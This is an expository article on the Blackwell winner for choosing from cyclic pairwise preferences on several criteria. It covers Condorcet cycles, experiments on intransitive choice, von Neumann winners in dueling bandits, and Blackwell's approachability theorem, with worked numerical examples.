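# The Blackwell winner: choosing from cyclic pairwise preferences on several criteria

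## Cycles and the randomised winner on one criterion, 1785 to 2015

A Blackwell winner is a set of probabilities for picking one option at random from a list, chosen so that the pick does as well as possible against every rival on several criteria at once. It is designed for cases where the options have only been compared in pairs. People can say which of two cars is more comfortable and which is faster, for example, but nobody gives either car a score. One car may lead on comfort and trail on speed, and the comparisons may run in a circle, so that every car loses to some other car. The person choosing states which win rates would be acceptable on each criterion, and the Blackwell winner is the set of probabilities whose win rates stay closest to that standard against whichever rival pushes them furthest from it. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues defined the concept in *Preference learning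 along multiple criteria* (2021, first released in 2020) and named it after the mathematician David Blackwell, whose 1956 work on games gave them the main idea. It extends an older solution for a single criterion, which starts from a puzzle about voting.

### Condorcet's cycle

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of the voters rank three candidates A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever candidate wins, two thirds of the voters would have preferred the same other candidate.

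The usual way to record such results is a preference matrix, which has a row and a column for every object being compared. The entry P(i, j) is the probability that object i wins a comparison with object j. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) set out the conventions in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*. Opposite entries sum to 1, so if A wins against B with probability 0.9, B wins against A with probability 0.1. An object compared with itself scores one half. Object i "beats" object j when P(i, j) is above one half. The probability can reflect a judge drawn at random from a crowd, or one judge who answers differently on different days, and readers cannot tell which from the matrix.

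An object that beats every other object is a Condorcet winner. There is an obvious case for choosing it when it exists, but Condorcet's own example has none, and long lists often lack one. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues drew random subsets from 136 methods of ranking search results and compared the methods in pairs, using simulated users browsing a broad topic. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner fell quickly as the subsets grew.

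Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, list the penalties of a cycle for whoever has to decide. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a little for each improvement, can start with B, pay to swap it for A, then for C, then for B again, and end up with the original object and less money. A committee with the same cycle can reach a decision by successive pairwise votes, but whoever writes the agenda controls the result. To get B through, they need only put A against C first. C wins that vote and then loses to B.

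### How several criteria make a cycle

Condorcet's cycle can also arise in one person's preferences, with criteria in place of groups of voters. In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi describes a person comparing three universities on research, teaching and outside impact. The person ranks them A, B, C on research; B, C, A on teaching; and C, A, B on outside impact. If the three criteria matter about equally and the person prefers whichever university is ahead on more of them, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though the ranking on each criterion is consistent.

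Requiring a larger majority would not rule out cycles. Bar-Hillel and Margalit show this with a rule that seems compelling. When two options are compared on twelve equally important criteria, the rule chooses the one that leads on at least eleven. With twelve options, it can still produce a cycle. Suppose the first criterion ranks the options from 1 to 12, and each further criterion moves the top option of the previous ranking to the bottom. Option 1 is then ahead of option 2 on every criterion except the one that ranks option 2 first. Option 2 is likewise ahead of option 3 on eleven criteria, and so on up to option 12, which is ahead of option 1 on eleven.

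Such cycles also arise outside specially arranged lists. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, studied majority voting over options that vary continuously in several dimensions, such as budgets with several headings. He proved that once cycles appear, they can generally be expected to cover virtually the whole space, so that a chain of majority votes leads from almost any option to almost any other. His voters could also be criteria, each with its own continuous scale.

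The psychologist Amos Tversky explained why such cycles occur in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He considered a person who compares two objects by taking the difference in subjective value on each dimension, converting it into an advantage or disadvantage with an increasing function, and adding the results. The object with the positive total wins. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions, this procedure avoids cycles only if every function is linear, meaning that twice the difference always counts for exactly twice as much. With two dimensions, the functions can be nonlinear, provided they are the same function up to a change of unit. With one dimension, there is never a cycle. Linear functions prevent cycles because the sum of the differences equals the difference between the two objects' total scores, and ranking objects by a single score cannot produce a cycle. Counting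 criteria is far from linear, since a tiny advantage on a criterion counts as much as a large one.

### Whether people choose in cycles

Sensible-looking rules can therefore produce cycles, but the evidence that people follow such rules is weaker than is commonly believed.

The mathematician Kenneth May made the first well-known test. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, held that preferences resting on many criteria should be expected to run in circles, and that no utility scale could represent them even approximately in many economic situations. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the experiment. May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time:

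| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

The three columns rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, and all of them chose A over B, B over C and C over A, in each case the candidate who ranks higher on two of the three criteria. The other 45 ordered the candidates consistently, 21 of them by intelligence alone.

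Seventeen cycles is close to what chance would produce. Three coin flips give a cycle a quarter of the time, so 62 students answering at random would have given 15 or 16. But if both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 17 cycles running in the same direction would be 1 in 65,536, so the answers were not random. The choices were hypothetical, however, and each student faced each pair only once, so there is no way to tell a settled cyclic preference from a change of mind between questions.

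Tversky looked for cycles in repeated choices between pairs of gambles. He used five gambles, a to e, running from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble's prize was 25 cents smaller than the one before, and its chance of winning was 1/24 higher. The prizes appeared as numbers but the chances only as shaded sectors of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart, which must produce a cycle. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for signs of this pattern and kept eight, who chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions.

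One of the eight participants chose a over b in 75 per cent of trials, b over c in 85 per cent, c over d in 80 per cent and d over e in 85 per cent, but chose a over e in only 15 per cent. Transitivity is the condition that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The majority choices of six of the eight contained a cycle, and Tversky could reject transitivity at the 5 per cent level for five of them. A participant who had described exactly the predicted strategy was asked whether it might lead to circular choices, and replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

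In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Of 36 students, 15 passed a similar screening. In their test session, their choices were cyclic on 30.7 per cent of the triples of applicants. Tversky expected 19.9 per cent from people with transitive tendencies who choose somewhat erratically.

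Four decades later, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argued in *Transitivity of Preferences* that this literature had confused varying preferences with circular ones. In their example, an academic adviser meets a student three times a week at one of three places, A, B or C. Given two of them, the adviser always picks the one nearer to that day's classroom. The order of preference is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over a term, the adviser therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. These rates form a cycle even though the adviser's preferences are never circular on any day. The days correspond to the voters in Condorcet's electorate.

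Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis, that a person has a consistent ranking at every moment but may change it from one moment to the next. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the probabilities of these three choices sum to at most 2, however the rankings are mixed. The adviser's probabilities sum to exactly 2, which the hypothesis allows. If a person chose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time and C over A 30 per cent of the time, the sum would be 2.1, which the hypothesis could not explain.

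Most of the evidence does not hold up by this standard. Among Tversky's eight screened participants, only one departed from the hypothesis by a statistically significant margin. The person whose choices are quoted above did not (p = 0.34), though Tversky had found that person's departure from transitivity significant at the 1 per cent level. The difference comes partly from the change of hypothesis and partly from the statistics. Tversky had used a reference distribution that does not apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities, and Iverson and Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that, on his own definition, only one of his violations remains significant after correction. Regenwetter and colleagues also examined 107 data sets that pooled choices across people, including May's, and found four significant violations, about as many as expected by chance. They then repeated the gamble experiment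 with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One student violated the hypothesis, in two of the three sets. In simulations, the test detected about 77 per cent of randomly chosen alternatives, so low power does not easily explain why so few violations were found.

That has not quite settled the question. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that can lead one person to choose in a cycle on a single criterion. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely sums: 2, 4 or 9 for the first, 1, 6 or 8 for the second, and 3, 5 or 7 for the third. The first pays more than the second with probability 5/9, and the same is true of the second over the third and the third over the first. Someone who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. In their experiment with lotteries of this general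 kind, cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they had allowed for noisy but transitive explanations. By contrast, in *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He returned to something close to May's setting, with repeated choices between potential romantic partners, and all four of the transitive models they fitted did better than the four that allow cycles.

Stable cyclic preferences within one person are probably uncommon and take some deliberate design to elicit. Cycles still matter for choosing a winner, because a preference matrix pools many judgements, and pooled judgements can be cyclic even when no single judgement is. Regenwetter and colleagues prefer this explanation for apparent cycles. Anyone who works from pooled comparisons can meet a cycle, whether the judges are students, simulated web users or, in recent experiments, language models.

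### A mixture that no object beats

If every object loses to some other object, no single object is a safe choice, but a random draw can be. A mixture π is a probability distribution over the objects, and choosing a mixture means drawing one object from it. The comparator is the object or mixture against which we judge the choice.

The theory of games supplies the argument. In a zero-sum game two players move at the same time and whatever one gains the other loses. Let each player secretly name an object, and let the first player win with probability P(i, j) when the names are i and j. If the players name their objects at random, following mixtures π and π′, the first player wins with probability

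p(π, π′) = Σ π(i) π′(j) P(i, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of objects. Rock, paper, scissors is a game of this form, and everybody knows how to avoid being exploited in it.

In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers every game of this type with finitely many moves. In general it should be a handicap to reveal one's strategy first. By von Neumann's theorem the handicap vanishes once players may randomise: the best win rate that the first player can guarantee after announcing π equals the best that the first player can get after hearing the opponent announce π′. In symbols,

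max over π of min over π′ of p(π, π′) = min over π′ of max over π of p(π, π′).

The common value is one half. Any mixture π ties with itself, so p(π, π) is one half. This is because the pairs (i, j) and (j, i) occur with the same weight, and P(i, j) and P(j, i) sum to 1. On the left side of the equation, the opponent can copy the π that the first player announces and hold the first player to one half, so the left side is at most one half. On the right side, the first player hears π′ and can copy it, so the right side is at least one half. Since the two sides are equal, both are exactly one half. Some mixture therefore wins with probability at least one half against every comparator, and in particular against every object. Dudík and colleagues named it the von Neumann winner.

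The same proof can be stated as two cases. Either some mixture wins at least half the time against every object, or some comparator mixture beats every object more than half the time. The second case is impossible, because the comparator would also have to beat itself more than half the time.

In a cycle with unequal probabilities, for example, A might beat B with probability 0.9, B beat C with 0.6, and C beat A with 0.7.

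| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **B** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The three winning probabilities sum to 2.2, above the maximum of 2 for judges with consistent rankings, so no group of such judges could have produced this matrix. The proof still holds, because it assumes nothing about the judges.

Chosen outright, A wins only 0.3 of the time against its worst comparator, B only 0.1, and C 0.4. Equal probabilities are not safe either, since A would beat that mixture about 57 per cent of the time. To find the winner, give A, B and C the weights x, y and z, and count how far each object stands above or below one half. Against A, object B is 0.4 below and C is 0.2 above, so the mixture holds its own only if 0.2z is at least 0.4y, that is, if z is at least 2y. Against B, the same reckoning requires 4x to be at least z.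 Against C, it requires y to be at least 2x. Chained together,

z ≥ 2y ≥ 4x ≥ z,

and a chain that ends where it began leaves no slack. So y = 2x and z = 4x, and since the weights sum to 1 the only von Neumann winner is (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). The check takes three lines:

- Against A: (1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5
- Against B: (1 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5
- Against C: (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 3.5 / 7 = 0.5

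A comparator that mixes the three gets an average of these results, which is again one half.

A wins its contest with B by the largest margin in the table but gets the smallest weight. C has to appear often because A beats B so heavily and only C beats A. In a cycle of three, each object's weight is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two.

Where a Condorcet winner exists, the von Neumann winner puts probability 1 on it. Every other object scores below one half against the Condorcet winner, so any mixture that gives weight to the others also scores below one half against it. The von Neumann winner's guarantee holds only before the draw. If the draw selects B in the example, nine judges in ten would have preferred A.

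### From voting theory to search engines

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed this winner in 1965 as a way for a group to settle a majority cycle. The group would choose by a lottery that no other lottery can beat. Peter Fishburn, an American decision theorist, arrived at the idea independently and in 1984 worked out its properties as a voting rule. Voting theorists still call it a maximal lottery. They fill in the matrix by counting ballots, and P(i, j) is the share of voters who put i above j.

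Dudík and colleagues came to the von Neumann winner from machine learning in 2015. A search engine can interleave the results of two ranking methods on one page and see whose results the user clicks. This shows which method did better, but not how good either one is. Researchers call learning from such contests the dueling bandits problem, after the slot machines of probability textbooks. Most earlier work on it had assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that a Condorcet winner exists. Dudík and colleagues dropped that assumption and aimed for the von Neumann winner, which always exists. Their matrix uses a scale from −1 to +1, with zero for a tie, and rescaling it gives the version used here.

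They also examined how random the winner is in practice. In more than a million matrices sampled from the search data, no winner spread its probability over more than five methods, and nearly all used one or three.

Two older rules also produce a winner when no Condorcet winner exists. The Borda winner, in its pairwise form, is the object with the highest chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from the list. The Copeland winner is the object that beats the largest number of others. Dudík and colleagues object that both rules are sensitive to duplicates, or "clones", because the winner depends on which other objects are on the list. This objection is especially strong in machine learning, where a large collection of candidate policies may contain many that behave identically.

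In the worked example, object A wins 57 per cent of the time against an opponent drawn at random from A, B and C, while C wins 53 per cent and B 40 per cent, so A is the Borda winner. If a second copy of C is added to the list, A drops to 50 per cent because it does badly against C, and C becomes the Borda winner with 52.5 per cent. With six copies of C on the list, B is the Borda winner. Adding copies of C therefore changes the winner even though the preferences between the three objects stay the same.

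Copeland's rule fails in a similar way. In the original cycle each object beats exactly one other, so all three tie for first place. If a copy of A is added, C beats two objects while B still beats one. Dudík and colleagues considered three ways of counting ties in a case like this, and under each of them the object in B's position is no longer a winner.

The von Neumann winner passes the test because a copy of C has the same win probabilities as C against every option. The weight of 4/7 can be divided between C and its copy in any proportion without changing any result, and the winner does as well against the copy as against C. Any winner on the longer list also becomes a winner on the shorter one when the weights of the copies are added together, so duplication can change only how the probability is shared among identical options.

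Immunity to clones has a drawback that some will consider serious. Dudík and colleagues give a matrix of five objects in which the von Neumann winner gives no probability to the fourth, even though that object beats three of its four rivals and has the best average record, which makes it both the Copeland and the Borda winner. The first three objects form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.75, and an equal mixture of those three beats the fourth about 52 per cent of the time. Someone who expects to face a typical rival has reason to prefer the fourth object, while someone who must answer to whichever rival a critic brings up has reason to prefer the mixture. The conflict seems to be rare in practice, since the von Neumann winner gave some probability to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9 per cent of the search matrices.

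### The assumption of linearity

The guarantee of one half depends on the linearity of the formula for p(π, π′), which makes a mixture's win probability the weighted average of its objects' win probabilities. If the draw happens first and the judge sees only the object drawn, linearity follows from arithmetic. If the judge compares the mixture itself with something else, as a passenger might after many rides in a car that varies its driving style at random, linearity is an assumption about human judgement and may be false.

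It can fail even for people who judge a lottery by its expected value. Suppose half of a population values A at 1 and B at 0, the other half values A at 0 and B at 1, and everyone values a compromise C at 0.6. Each pair of objects splits the population evenly, so every entry in the preference matrix is one half and every mixture is a von Neumann winner, including a fair coin flip between A and B. But everyone values the coin flip at 0.5, so the whole population prefers C to it. *Implicit Intransitivity Under Majority Rule with Mixed Motions* contains related examples, in which majority preferences are transitive over the original options but become cyclic once people may also vote for lotteries over them.

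Linearity can also err in the other direction. It implies that a mixture of two objects, A and B, can never beat both. Draws of A tie with A, so the mixture beats A only if B does. Likewise, it beats B only if A does, and A and B cannot beat each other. But people who dislike extremes may prefer the mixture to either object. In the driving example of Bhatia and colleagues, a majority prefers an even mix of a comfortable policy and a fast one to either policy alone.

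## Games with vector payoffs: Blackwell's theorem of 1956

Asking people about comfort and speed separately gives two win rates for each pair of cars instead of one. The von Neumann winner comes from a game in which each player tries to win as often as possible, and that aim is unclear when there are two win rates. One car may win 60 per cent of its comparisons on comfort and 30 per cent on speed, while another wins 40 per cent on comfort and 50 per cent on speed. Neither result is better until somebody decides how to trade comfort against speed.

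David Blackwell took up games of this kind in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), an eight-page paper he submitted in September 1954, the year he moved from Howard University to Berkeley. He had met von Neumann during a fellowship at Princeton, according to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026). Blackwell asked whether a player can force the payoff into a target set, which contains every payoff vector the player would accept. The older question of how much a player can win is a special case, since winning at least c means getting a payoff in the set of numbers from c upwards.

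### Two ways to hit a target

A target set is achievable if the player has a single strategy whose payoff lies in the set whatever the opponent does, even if the player announces the strategy in advance. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, call such a set "satisfiable", and other authors call it "forceable". A weaker condition, which Abernethy and colleagues call "response-satisfiable", requires only that for each strategy of the opponent, the player has some strategy whose payoff lies in the set. The player's strategy can depend on the opponent's, so the player may need to know the opponent's strategy first. In both definitions a strategy can be a mixture, and its payoff is then the average over the draws.

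When the payoff is a single number and the target is "at least c", the two conditions are equivalent, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem the player can guarantee the same payoff whether they move first or second.

The equivalence fails with vector payoffs, as Abernethy and colleagues show with a small game. Each player names a number between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair of numbers named, and the target is the set of pairs whose two numbers are equal. A player who hears the opponent's number first can hit the target by repeating it, but a player who has to speak first can hit it only by luck.

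### Two objects that split the criteria

The same thing happens with pairwise preferences, as Bhatia and colleagues show with an example of two objects and two criteria. Object 1 always beats object 2 on the first criterion and always loses to it on the second. The target is a score of at least one half on both criteria.

Suppose the player chooses object 1 with probability p and object 2 with probability 1 − p. Since an object ties with itself, the scores are:

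| | first criterion | second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **against object 1** | p/2 | 1 − p/2 |
| **against object 2** | 1/2 + p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

A player who moves second can easily reach the target by copying whatever mixture the opponent has announced, which gives a score of one half on each criterion.

Suppose the player moves first and chooses object 1 with probability p. The opponent can then pick the row of the table that is worse for the player. The player's lowest score is p/2 on the first criterion, against object 1, and (1 − p)/2 on the second, against object 2. Raising p increases the first minimum and decreases the second, so the most the player can guarantee on both criteria is 1/4, at p = 1/2. Choosing object 1 with certainty would guarantee 1/2 on the first criterion but 0 on the second.

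If the player chooses object 1 with probability p and the opponent chooses it with probability q, the player scores 1/2 + (p − q)/2 on the first criterion and 1/2 − (p − q)/2 on the second. The two scores sum to 1, so both can reach one half only when p equals q. The gap arises because the player has to match q, as in the game of Abernethy and colleagues, but cannot be sure of matching it before the opponent has chosen it.

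Bhatia and colleagues extend the example to more objects by adding pairs of the same kind, with ties between objects from different pairs. The target still cannot be reached, but the shortfall is smaller. An even mixture of d such objects guarantees 1/2 − 1/(2d) on both criteria, which is 0.45 for ten objects.

### Approaching the target over many rounds

Blackwell's solution was to have the two players repeat the game. In each round they choose simultaneously, knowing what happened in the earlier rounds. The player now cares only about the average payoff vector so far. A target set is approachable if the player can bring this average as close to the set as desired and keep it there, whatever the opponent does. The definition in Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), *Approachability in repeated games*, allows for chance. For any small distance and any small probability, there must be a round after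 which the chance that the average is ever farther than that distance from the set is below that probability. This round must be the same for every opponent.

Blackwell's theorem covers target sets that are closed (they include their boundary) and convex (they contain the line segment between any two of their points). Such a set is approachable exactly when it is response-satisfiable. A player who can answer each opposing strategy may be unable to guarantee a payoff in the set in a single round, but can make the average payoff approach the set over many rounds.

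One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the opponent has a strategy against which the player's possible expected payoffs all lie outside the target. These payoffs form a convex set. If the opponent plays this strategy in every round, the average payoff converges to that set, which is a fixed distance from the target.

For the other direction Blackwell used half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a straight line, or of a plane when there are three criteria. It is the set of vectors whose weighted sum is at least some number c, so trying to force the payoff into a half-space is a game with a single payoff, the weighted sum. Suppose the player can answer every opposing strategy with a payoff in the target. Those payoffs also lie in any half-space that contains the target, so the player can keep the weighted sum at c or above when moving second. By von Neumann's theorem, the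 player can also do this when moving first. Every half-space that contains the target is therefore achievable in a single round, even when the target itself is not.

Blackwell's strategy exploits this by replacing the target with a different half-space each time. In every round, the player does the following:

1. Work out the average payoff vector so far. If it lies in the target, play anything.
2. Otherwise, find the point of the target nearest to the average.
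3. Draw the line through that point at right angles to the segment that joins it to the average. The whole target lies on the far side of this line, because the target is convex.
4. Play a strategy that keeps the next payoff on the target's side of the line, whatever the opponent does.

In the two-object example, these steps amount to choosing whichever object is strong on the criterion whose average has fallen below one half. Suppose this is the first criterion. The nearest point of the target then has a first score of one half and the same second score as the current average, so the half-space is "at least one half on the first criterion". Object 1 ensures this by itself, since it either wins or ties on that criterion.

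Suppose the player opens with object 1 and the opponent with object 2, for a payoff of (1, 0). The second criterion is behind, so the player switches to object 2. If the opponent also names object 2, the payoff is (1/2, 1/2) and the average moves to (3/4, 1/4). If the opponent names object 1, the payoff is (0, 1) and the average moves to (1/2, 1/2). The shortfall of the criterion that is behind can never grow, and its total is never more than half a win short of what the target requires. After T rounds, each criterion's average is therefore at most 1/(2T) below one half, or 0.005 after a hundred rounds. A player who has to commit to one mixture can fall short by 0.25.

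### Why the distance shrinks

Convergence is usually slower than in this example, but the general argument uses little more than the Pythagorean theorem. *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching* (Kroer, 2020) gives a compact version.

Let D(t) be the distance from the average to the target after t rounds, and let z be the nearest point of the target. The new average gives weight t/(t + 1) to the old average and weight 1/(t + 1) to the new payoff. Seen from z, the old average lies on one side of the line and the new payoff on the other side or on the line itself, so the angle between them is at least a right angle. When two arrows meet at such an angle, the squared length of their sum is at most the sum of their squared lengths. Hence

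(t + 1)² D(t + 1)² ≤ t² D(t)² + (distance from the new payoff to z)².

The quantity t × D(t) is the total shortfall built up over t rounds, and the inequality limits how fast its square can grow. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with k criteria the last term is at most k. After T rounds the squared total is at most kT, and dividing by the number of rounds gives

D(T) ≤ √(k/T).

With two criteria, 200 rounds are enough to bring the average within 0.1 of the target, and halving that distance takes four times as many rounds. If the player draws objects at random, the randomness adds an error that shrinks at the same rate. In *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026) bound the distance after T rounds of a general game by 2L/√T, where L is the maximum length of a payoff vector.

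The argument depends on step 4. If the player only aimed at the target and sometimes landed on the wrong side of the line, the angle could be acute, and the total shortfall could grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Which targets are approachable

In a game of pairwise comparisons, the player can always answer the opponent's strategy by copying it. Copying gives one half on every criterion, so the box target of one half on every criterion is approachable for every preference tensor, with any number of objects and criteria.

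A box target is not approachable if it sets a minimum score above one half on any criterion. If it requires at least 0.55 on comfort, for instance, the opponent can play the von Neumann winner for comfort in every round, and then no answer scores above one half on comfort. A box target is therefore approachable exactly when none of its minimum scores exceeds one half.

Other vector games have no such shortcut. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that deciding whether a target is approachable is NP-hard, even when the target only sets a minimum for each component. This means that no known method works in reasonable time on all large cases. An approximate answer can be computed in reasonable time if the number of components is fixed, but the time grows exponentially with that number.

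They also studied the case where the opponent sees the player's actual move in each round before replying. This makes no difference in the two-object example, because the player's rule names an object without randomizing and is safe against either reply. But in the earlier cycle of A, B and C, every object has a rival that holds it to a win rate of 0.4 or less. An opponent who sees which object was drawn can always name that rival, so the target of one half is no longer approachable, even on this single criterion.

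### The link with regret

Blackwell's theorem is closely related to a large part of machine learning. A learner's regret is how much less it earned in total than the best single option would have earned over the same rounds. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to zero in the long run, even when an adversary sets the payoffs. James Hannan found the first such algorithm in the 1950s. At about the same time, Blackwell pointed out in "Controlled random walks" that approachability yields an algorithm with much the same guarantee.

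To see how, let the payoff vector have one entry for each option, equal to the option's payoff in the round minus the expected payoff of the learner's own choice. This difference is the option's regret. The target is the set of vectors with no positive entry. The nearest point of the target to the current average is that average with its positive entries set to zero, so only the options with positive average regret matter for the next move. Blackwell's strategy gives each of these options a probability in proportion to its average regret. With those probabilities as weights, the regrets in the next round sum to zero whatever the payoffs are, so the new vector lands on the line that step 4 requires. Both Kroer and *Blackwell Online Learning for Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Peng and Zhu, 2020) derive this method, known as regret matching.

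Abernethy and colleagues proved the converse, that any no-regret algorithm for problems with linear costs can be converted into a strategy for approaching a target set. In each round, the algorithm chooses a direction, which amounts to a set of weights on the criteria, and the player makes a move that is safe for those weights. The algorithm's reward is larger for directions in which the payoff goes further beyond the target, so it keeps choosing directions in which the player does worst. Because the algorithm has little regret, no fixed direction would have given a much larger average shortfall than the directions it chose, and the player was safe in all of those. The average payoff must therefore be close to the target.

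This result lets people who need to approach a target set use decades of work on regret. Lee and colleagues list other problems that are equivalent in the same sense. One is calibrated forecasting, where, for example, it should rain on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain.

### A choice made only once

In a repeated game, the player can make up later for a poor result on one criterion, because only the average counts. The player can also watch the opponent and adapt. Someone choosing a driving policy to install in a car, or a candidate to appoint, has neither advantage, because they choose once and critics can then compare the choice with any rival.

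For a single criterion, a player can simulate the repeated game and use the resulting frequencies as a mixture. Algorithms such as regret matching are a standard way to solve ordinary zero-sum games like this. For several criteria, the method can fail because the frequencies depend on the opponent. In the two-object example, a player who follows Blackwell's strategy will name object 1 in all but at most one round against an opponent who always names object 1, and will settle on object 2 against an opponent who always names object 2. Play comes close to the target in both cases, but neither set of frequencies gives a mixture that would be safe against both opponents.

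In *Games with Vector Payoffs*, Corley still considered it unresolved whether vector payoffs allow a theory like the standard one, and noted that Blackwell's result is asymptotic and concerns repeated games. Corley's approach starts from Pareto optimality, under which a result is acceptable if no other result is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. This condition helps little with the two objects because their scores always sum to 1. A gain on one criterion is therefore an equal loss on the other, and every mixture is Pareto optimal against any given opponent.

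For a single choice, the target of one half on every criterion is achievable only if one mixture is a von Neumann winner on all the criteria at once. No such mixture exists when one car beats every rival on comfort and a different car beats every rival on speed. People usually compare options on several criteria because the criteria disagree, so a method needs to handle this case. Bhatia and colleagues kept Blackwell's target set but considered a single choice instead of repeated play, and looked for the mixture that stays closest to that set against its worst comparator.

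## The Blackwell winner defined, 2020

Bhatia and colleagues introduce their concept with a choice between two policies for driving an autonomous car. Policy A aims at comfort and policy B at speed. When people compare the two overall, 60 per cent prefer A, so A is the von Neumann winner. But a majority prefers a third policy, R, which mixes A and B half and half, to each of them. The figures are illustrative, although they resemble the results of the researchers' own user study.

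Under linearity, a mixture of two objects can never beat both, and R should beat A in only 45 per cent of comparisons, the average of A's 50 and B's 40. Bhatia and colleagues' explanation is that the overall question combines several others. A does badly on speed and B does badly on comfort, while R is acceptable on both, so people who dislike a serious weakness choose R. The overall comparisons alone cannot show this. Bhatia and colleagues therefore propose asking about each criterion separately and assuming linearity only within a criterion. Linearity can hold for comfort and for speed but fail overall if people combine the criteria non-linearly. People may also answer simpler questions more accurately, since they tend to use rules of thumb when a question is complicated.

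Per-criterion linearity is a weaker assumption, but it can also fail, even for a criterion as simple as speed. Suppose everyone can tell that B is faster than A. If the car picks one style at random for each ride, R beats A on speed 75 per cent of the time, because it always wins when it drives like B and wins half the time when it drives like A. If the car instead switches styles during the ride, its average speed is between theirs, so everyone will judge it faster than A. The win rate is then 100 per cent, not the 75 per cent that the formula gives.

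### Scores, targets and distances

The definition starts from d objects and k criteria. Each criterion has its own preference matrix, and the k matrices together form the preference tensor P. Preferences on a criterion may be cyclic, and the matrix for one criterion need not resemble the matrix for another. On criterion j, a mixture π beats a mixture π′ with probability

p(π, π′; j) = Σ π(i) π′(i′) P(i, i′; j),

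where the sum runs over all pairs of objects i and i′. This is the formula for a single criterion with a label added, and it contains the assumption of per-criterion linearity. The k probabilities for one pair of mixtures form the score vector P(π, π′).

To put round numbers on the driving example, let A beat B on comfort 70 per cent of the time, and let B beat A on speed 70 per cent of the time. The score vectors, with comfort first and speed second, are:

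| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| **B** | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| **R** | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The person choosing then names a target set S of all the score vectors they would accept. S must be monotone: if it contains a vector, it also contains every vector that is at least as high on all criteria. Bhatia and colleagues draw two such sets for the driving example. One is a box that requires at least 0.4 on comfort and at least 0.4 on speed. The other requires at least 0.3 on each and a total of at least 0.9, so a low score on one criterion must be offset by a higher score on the other.

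With the numbers in the table, the box accepts only one mixture of A and B, which is R. Any mixture with more weight on A than on B scores below 0.4 on speed against B, and any mixture with more weight on B scores below 0.4 on comfort against A. With the same preferences, the set with the total accepts every mixture, including A and B themselves, because the speed and comfort scores always sum to 1 and neither falls below 0.3.

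If no single mixture keeps its score vector in S against every comparator, the target is not achievable, and the chooser needs to measure how far a score vector falls short. Bhatia and colleagues use the distance from the vector to the nearest point of S, and they allow any norm (a rule for measuring the length of a vector). For a box target, one norm gives the largest shortfall on any criterion and another gives the sum of the shortfalls. Falling short by 0.10 on both criteria is better than falling short by 0.15 on only one if the largest shortfall counts, but worse if the sum counts.

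For each mixture, let v(π) be its distance from the target against whichever comparator makes that distance largest:

v(π) = max over π′ of the distance from P(π, π′) to S.

A Blackwell winner is a mixture π that minimizes v(π). The chooser commits to π first and the comparator comes second. This is the harder order of play from Blackwell's games, and there are no later rounds in which to recover. If the target is achievable, the winners are the mixtures that achieve it. Otherwise, they are the mixtures that come closest to it in the worst case. Changing the tensor, target or norm can change the winner.

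### Existence, ties and the comparators that matter

A Blackwell winner always exists because v is continuous. If a mixture's probabilities change slightly, its scores change slightly, and so does its distance from the target. For the largest-shortfall distance, Bhatia and colleagues show that v changes by no more than the sum of the absolute changes in the individual probabilities. A continuous function over all mixtures of a finite list of objects must reach its minimum somewhere. This argument does not use the minimax theorem.

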